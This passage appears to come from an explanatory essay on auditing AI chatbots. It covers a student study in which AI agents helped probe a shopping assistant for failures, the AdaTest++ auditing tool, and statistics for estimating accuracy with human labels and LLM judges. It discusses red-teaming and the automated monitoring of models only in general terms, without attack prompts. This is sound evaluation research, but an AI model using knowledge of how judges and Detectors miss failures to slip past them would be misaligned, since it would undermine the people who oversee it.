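In February 2026, 71 students from one university course used the system to audit a simulated shopping assistant. Most had never done this kind of testing. Each student spent 12 minutes working with the agents and 12 minutes without them, and about half started with the agents. Their task was to find as many failures as they could by sending probes, which are messages meant to make the assistant fail.

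| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Probes sent | 248 | 310 |
| Successful probes | 11 | 51 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Average number of approaches each student tried | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Turns that students rated as high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The average success rate more than tripled with the agents, but only 30 of the 71 students did better. Six did worse, and the other 35 had no successful probes with or without the agents.

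Individual students tried a wider range of approaches with the agents' help, but as a group they covered every approach and every type of failure even without it. So a company that can recruit 71 auditors may gain less variety from the agents than one with only three.

Twenty-four students said the agent's suggestions led them to consider ideas they might not have had themselves. But the suggestions could also narrow a student's search. Six students described becoming anchored to them, and one noticed that their own later probes had begun to resemble the agent's.

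When the students went on to judge the replies, they rarely departed from the agents' output. The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 turns. Students chose the same failure category as the Detector in 264 of these, and the same severity in 222. They submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unedited. One student admitted that with AI "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

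### Who decided that a probe had succeeded?

A probe counted as successful if the student who sent it concluded that it had worked. No independent expert checked whether the assistant had really failed. Another language model, GPT-5.2, extracted the student's conclusion from their notes and final report. Its instructions, given in an appendix, were to count ambiguous notes as successes.

This matters because an agent had used the Detector's verdict to draft most of the reports in the assisted condition. The Detector might flag a harmless reply, the agent might write it up as a failure, and the student might submit the draft without reading it. GPT-5.2 would then record the Detector's mistake as the student's opinion. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the higher success rate may partly reflect how students interpreted the replies. They suggest having experts judge the conversations without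 knowing which ones involved AI help.

Probes that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time when the agents were available, compared with 4.4 per cent when they were not. The students may have learned from the suggestions they saw. They may also have been readier to call a reply a failure when they could see the Detector's verdict. The study can't separate these explanations.

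The students can't have adopted every verdict, though, because there were only 51 successes, so at least 224 of the 275 flagged turns did not count as successes. This also makes the 264 matching categories harder to interpret, since most of them must come from turns in which the assistant was scored as having coped.

Agreement with the Detector alone wouldn't prove that the students made mistakes, just as loan officers who usually agree with an accurate model may be right to do so. If the Detector chose the right category in only 200 of the 275 turns, students must have accepted at least 64 wrong ones, but nobody independently established the right categories. Reports that students left unedited may also have been accurate, and with 12 minutes to find failures, students had little reason to polish the wording.

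Auditors may still be accepting some of the Detector's mistakes. It flagged 89 per cent of turns, and some students complained that it flagged harmless replies. Experiments on automation bias in single decisions also suggest that people will accept some wrong verdicts. A company could test this by planting incorrect flags and counting how many its auditors dismiss.

Park and colleagues distinguish between giving people material to reason with and doing part of the reasoning for them. A suggested test message leaves the auditor to interpret the reply, while a flag or a finished report already contains an interpretation. The lender could keep the suggestions but hide the Detector's verdict until the auditor has recorded her own. She would still benefit if the Detector caught something she missed, and the lender would learn how often the two disagree.

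### An earlier design that left the verdict to people

Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, gave the AI a smaller part. Their tool, AdaTest++, works as follows:

1. The auditor asks a language model for tests in plain words, such as sentences about friendship.
2. The tool runs these tests on the system under audit and displays the results.
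3. The auditor marks each result "Pass", "Fail" or "Not Sure".
4. She files the tests in a tree of topics, which shows how many have passed and failed in each, and then asks for more tests wherever she suspects a problem.

To help less experienced auditors, the researchers watched six experts at work and turned their strategies into templates for requests to a language model. One expert was testing a system that classifies sentences as positive or negative. It had labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive. The expert guessed that it would misread other sentences that begin happily and end badly. She could then ask the language model to write more of them instead of writing them herself.

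Six practitioners at a technology company then used the tool for half an hour each. Three audited a commercial sentiment classifier and three a question-answering bot built on GPT-3, now a very old model. They found 0.83 failures a minute on average. The tool's language model generated the tests that exposed 80 per cent of the failures in the classifier and 64 per cent of those in the bot. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many failures the same people would have found without the tool.

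Leaving the verdict to people didn't prevent every bias. Two participants who suspected that the bot was bad at arithmetic didn't save the sums it got right. Rastogi and colleagues regard this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. If a bot gets five of 25 sums wrong and the auditor saves only those five, her record will make it look as if the bot always fails.

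The "Not Sure" button was also informative. One practitioner used it when the classifier gave the label "positive" to a sentence about a single mother working to support her children. "Neutral" was also a plausible answer, and nobody had specified which was right. An auditor who could choose only between "Pass" and "Fail" could not have recorded that uncertainty.

### Auditing the auditing agents

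After the student experiment, Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners who worked at or with the same online marketplace. One said that her team used to test systems by trying to make them fail, but now "our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents" that do this testing.

The practitioners wanted to repeat tests that had found a problem after engineers had tried to fix it. Suppose an audit of the lender's chatbot finds 50 failures in March and 30 in June. The chatbot may have improved, but the count could also have fallen because the lender switched to a Detector that flags less, or because the agent that suggests tests became outdated. Park and colleagues therefore recommend recording which version of each agent the auditors used, what the agent wrote and what the auditors changed, along with the full conversation and the reasons for the verdict.

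Park and colleagues also want companies to evaluate the auditing agents. In their study, these agents and the shopping assistant all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, so they might well have shared some blind spots. To find out how good a Detector is, a company needs people who haven't seen its flags to judge the same replies. If Park and colleagues had used the students' categories for this, the Detector would have appeared 96 per cent accurate.

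### How many answers must a person check?

A reference label is a human verdict on one output, used as the standard for measuring a system or an automated judge. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) examines how to get the most from a limited number of these labels. A company can have people check a sample of the system's answers directly. It can also use the labels to measure the errors of an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another system's outputs, and then have the judge grade everything.

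Suppose the lender's chatbot has answered 10,000 factual questions from customers, and 82 per cent of the answers are right. The lender doesn't know this and wants an estimate with a standard error of 2 percentage points, so that about 95 per cent of such estimates would fall within 4 points of the truth. If people check a random sample, the number of labels it needs is approximately

*θ(1 − θ)/(standard error)² = (0.82 × 0.18)/0.02² = 369*

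where *θ* is the true accuracy.

The sample has to be random. If an auditor chose 369 answers herself and found 82 per cent of them right, she would know almost nothing for certain about the other 9,631, so the chatbot's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 3 to 99 per cent. So auditors can't use the failures they find with HAAC or AdaTest++ to estimate how often a system fails, however useful those failures are for fixing it.

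The lender may be able to manage with fewer labels if the chatbot reports how confident it is in each answer. Such reports are often badly calibrated. Choi and colleagues tested one model whose average confidence was nearly 60 percentage points higher than its accuracy. But the lender can use confidence to sort the answers into groups without believing the numbers. The stratified estimator is

*estimated accuracy = π₁m₁ + π₂m₂ + … + πₖmₖ*

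Each *π* is a group's share of all the answers, and each *m* is the proportion of that group's checked answers that were right.

Suppose the chatbot gave 8,000 answers with high confidence, of which 90 per cent are right, and 2,000 with low confidence, of which 50 per cent are right. Reviewers check a random 100 from each group and find that 90 of the high-confidence answers and 50 of the low-confidence ones are right. Pooling the two samples would give an estimated accuracy of 70 per cent, which is too low because low-confidence answers make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the total. The stratified estimator gives (0.8 × 90) + (0.2 × 50), or 82 per cent.

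If the lender divides the labels among the groups in proportion to their size, it needs about 305 labels instead of 369. A poor division can remove the benefit of grouping. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a set of multiple-choice questions, using 200 labels each time. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they divided the labels equally between confidence groups of very different sizes, and 2.46 when they divided them in proportion to size. Ignoring confidence would have given about 2.8, so equal division was worse than not grouping the answers.

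### Correcting an LLM judge

An LLM judge can grade all 10,000 answers, but it will make mistakes. Let *q* be its acceptance rate, the share of all answers that it accepts as right. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its false-positive rate, *a*, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

*q = sθ + a(1 − θ)*

and solving for the true accuracy gives the corrected estimate

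*θ = (q − a)/(s − a)*

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies this correction as the 1978 Rogan-Gladen estimator, which estimates how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

The lender can read *q* off the judge's verdicts, but it needs human labels to estimate *s* and *a*. With the best mix of right and wrong examples, the number it needs is approximately

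*[θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(a(1 − a))]² / [(s − a)² × (standard error)²]*

The table compares two judges that accept 95 per cent of right answers but differ in how many wrong ones they let through.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, *s* | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False-positive rate, *a* | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Acceptance rate, *q* | 85.1% | 79.7% |
| Corrected estimate | (0.851 − 0.40)/0.55 = 82% | (0.797 − 0.10)/0.85 = 82% |
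| Share of its verdicts that are right | 88.7% | 94.1% |
| Human labels needed for a standard error of 2 points | 589 | 187 |

With the strict judge, the lender needs about half as many labels as the 369 for direct checking. The lenient judge would increase the lender's work, although nearly nine in ten of its verdicts are right. The correction divides by *s − a*, so the closer *s* and *a* are, the more it magnifies errors in estimating them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the difference is small. A judge that accepted every answer would be right 82 per cent of the time here, but its verdicts would be useless because *s* and *a* would both equal 1.

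If the lender skipped the correction and reported the lenient judge's acceptance rate, it would report an accuracy of 85.1 per cent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) argues that most evaluations either treat the judge's output as the truth or rely on rough fixes, such as asking the judge several times. More verdicts from the same judge would make the lender more confident in the 85.1 per cent figure without correcting it.

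The figures of 589 and 187 rest on two idealised assumptions. The first is that the judge's verdicts are unlimited and free. The second is that the lender can choose the best mix of right and wrong answers for people to label, although it doesn't know which are which until somebody has checked them. If it chose answers at random, it would need about 679 labels instead of 589 with the lenient judge, and about 191 instead of 187 with the strict one. The second assumption therefore matters more with a bad judge than with a good one.

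### Do real judges save labels?

Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each set. Calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than direct checking in only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, which has text questions, and in none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images.

The best result came from GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.5's verdicts were right 89 per cent of the time, and direct checking would have taken 1.45 times as many labels as calibrating the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84 per cent of its verdicts were right, but calibrating the judge would have taken about four times as many labels as direct checking. It seems plausible that judging gets harder as the judged system improves and its remaining mistakes become less obvious, though two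 pairs are too few to establish a rule.

Running an AI judge also costs money. Among the six favourable pairs, using the judge was cheaper overall only if a human label cost more than about $0.09 in the best case and more than $21.55 in the worst.

LLM judges can do better on other tasks. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, compares an LLM judge with human labels on 300 answers. The published counts imply that the judge accepted about 93 per cent of correct answers and 7 per cent of incorrect ones. By Choi and colleagues' formula, a judge this accurate would more than halve the number of human labels needed. The human annotators on this task could compare each answer with a reference answer, whereas the judges in Choi and colleagues' experiments had to work out whether an answer was right without one. The lender's judge might be similarly reliable at checking a quoted interest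 rate against the price list, but not at deciding whether the chatbot gave sensible advice.

The way a company combines human labels with the judge's verdicts matters too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers a method called PPI++, which starts with a randomly chosen sample that people have labelled:

*accuracy = share right in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's acceptance rate on the other answers − its acceptance rate in the labelled sample)*

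If the judge accepts more of the other answers than of those in the sample, the sample was probably harder than average, so the method raises the estimate. The weight *λ* is small when the judge is poor. With plentiful verdicts and the best possible *λ*, the lender would need about 239 labels with the lenient judge and 126 with the strict one, so even the lenient judge would save work. The result of six pairs out of 56 therefore applies to only one way of using a judge, and other ways may need fewer labels. In practice, the lender would have to estimate *λ* from the same labels, which can add considerable uncertainty when it has few of them.

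With the older correction, the lender might be able to reuse its estimates of *s* and *a* for later versions of the chatbot, but only if the judge makes the same errors on each version. Suppose the lender has measured a false-positive rate of 0.10, but an update makes the chatbot's wrong answers more persuasive and the rate rises to 0.40. If the chatbot's accuracy is still 82 per cent, the judge will now accept 85.1 per cent of the answers. With the old rates, the corrected estimate would be (0.851 − 0.10)/0.85, or 88 per cent, and the lender would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had become more accurate.

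### When the human labels are wrong

The calculations so far assume that every human label is correct. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues apply the same equation to people. A reviewer who accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones makes errors at the same rates as the strict judge. If such reviewers checked a random sample of the chatbot's answers, they would accept about 79.7 per cent, and the lender would underestimate the chatbot's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points however many answers they checked.

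The lender could correct for this if it knew the reviewers' error rates. But it can't work these out from one label per answer, because it sees only how many answers the reviewers accepted. It would need several people to label the same answers, or experts to settle the hard cases.

Labelling errors also affect a judge's measured performance. If the lender treats its reviewers' labels as the truth, it will measure how often the judge agrees with the reviewers, not how often the judge is right. The judge will be marked right when it and a reviewer both accept a fluent but wrong answer, and marked wrong when it catches a mistake that the reviewer missed.

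For *AMA-Bench*, at least two people labelled each answer, and a third settled disagreements when necessary. If the lender did this for 369 answers and its reviewers disagreed about 15 per cent of them, it would pay for about 793 labels. For *Tiny Moves* (2026), two people labelled without seeing each other's labels or the LLM judge's verdicts, and an error counted only if both flagged it. This rule guards against false alarms but can miss real errors. If each person notices 80 per cent of real errors, and what one misses is independent of what the other misses, both will notice only 64 per cent, and the other 36 per cent will be labelled "no error".

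Recent comparisons suggest that human labels can differ a lot. These comparisons often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) compares the majority verdict of paid online annotators with the researchers' carefully checked labels for 60 responses from AI systems. Kappa was 0.62 for whether a response leaked information and 0.39 for whether it omitted something. Calibrating an AI judge on the majority verdicts could therefore give quite different results from calibrating it on the researchers' labels.

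In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators checked whether AI responses broke given rules. An LLM judge agreed with them 86.7 per cent of the time (kappa 0.71), about as well as they agreed with one another. This is a reasonable argument for using the judge in place of one more annotator. But agreement doesn't show that the judge or the annotators are accurate, because people and models can make the same mistakes.

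### When there is no correct label

Even with perfect annotators, the formulas wouldn't work for every question. They assume that each answer is either right or wrong, so that when two people disagree, one of them has made a mistake. That is reasonable for checking an interest rate quoted by a chatbot, but much less so for judging whether a message to a customer in debt is humiliating. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tests LLM judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers and treats those preferences as the ground truth, although another person might have preferred the other answer.

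Methods for cleaning up labels can make the problem worse. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes the Dawid-Skene method of 1979, which uses repeated labels of the same items to estimate both the true labels and each annotator's error rates. It can help a company discount careless annotators without an answer key, but it may mistake a consistent minority opinion for carelessness. In the earlier example, seven of the eight people who had been bankrupt found the message to customers in debt humiliating, while nearly everyone else accepted it. If the same people disagreed in this way about many messages, the method would probably treat the seven as unreliable and give their objections little weight.

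The lender can avoid this by asking how many formerly bankrupt customers find a message humiliating. That is a fact it can estimate, although whether the message is humiliating may be a matter of opinion. It could collect labels from these customers separately and measure the judge's errors against those labels. A judge that wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the messages that customers in general object to might accept 60 per cent of those that formerly bankrupt customers object to. The lender might then find that 95 per cent of its messages are acceptable to most customers, but only 70 per cent are acceptable to most of those who have been bankrupt. Its managers would still have to decide whether 70 per cent is good enough.
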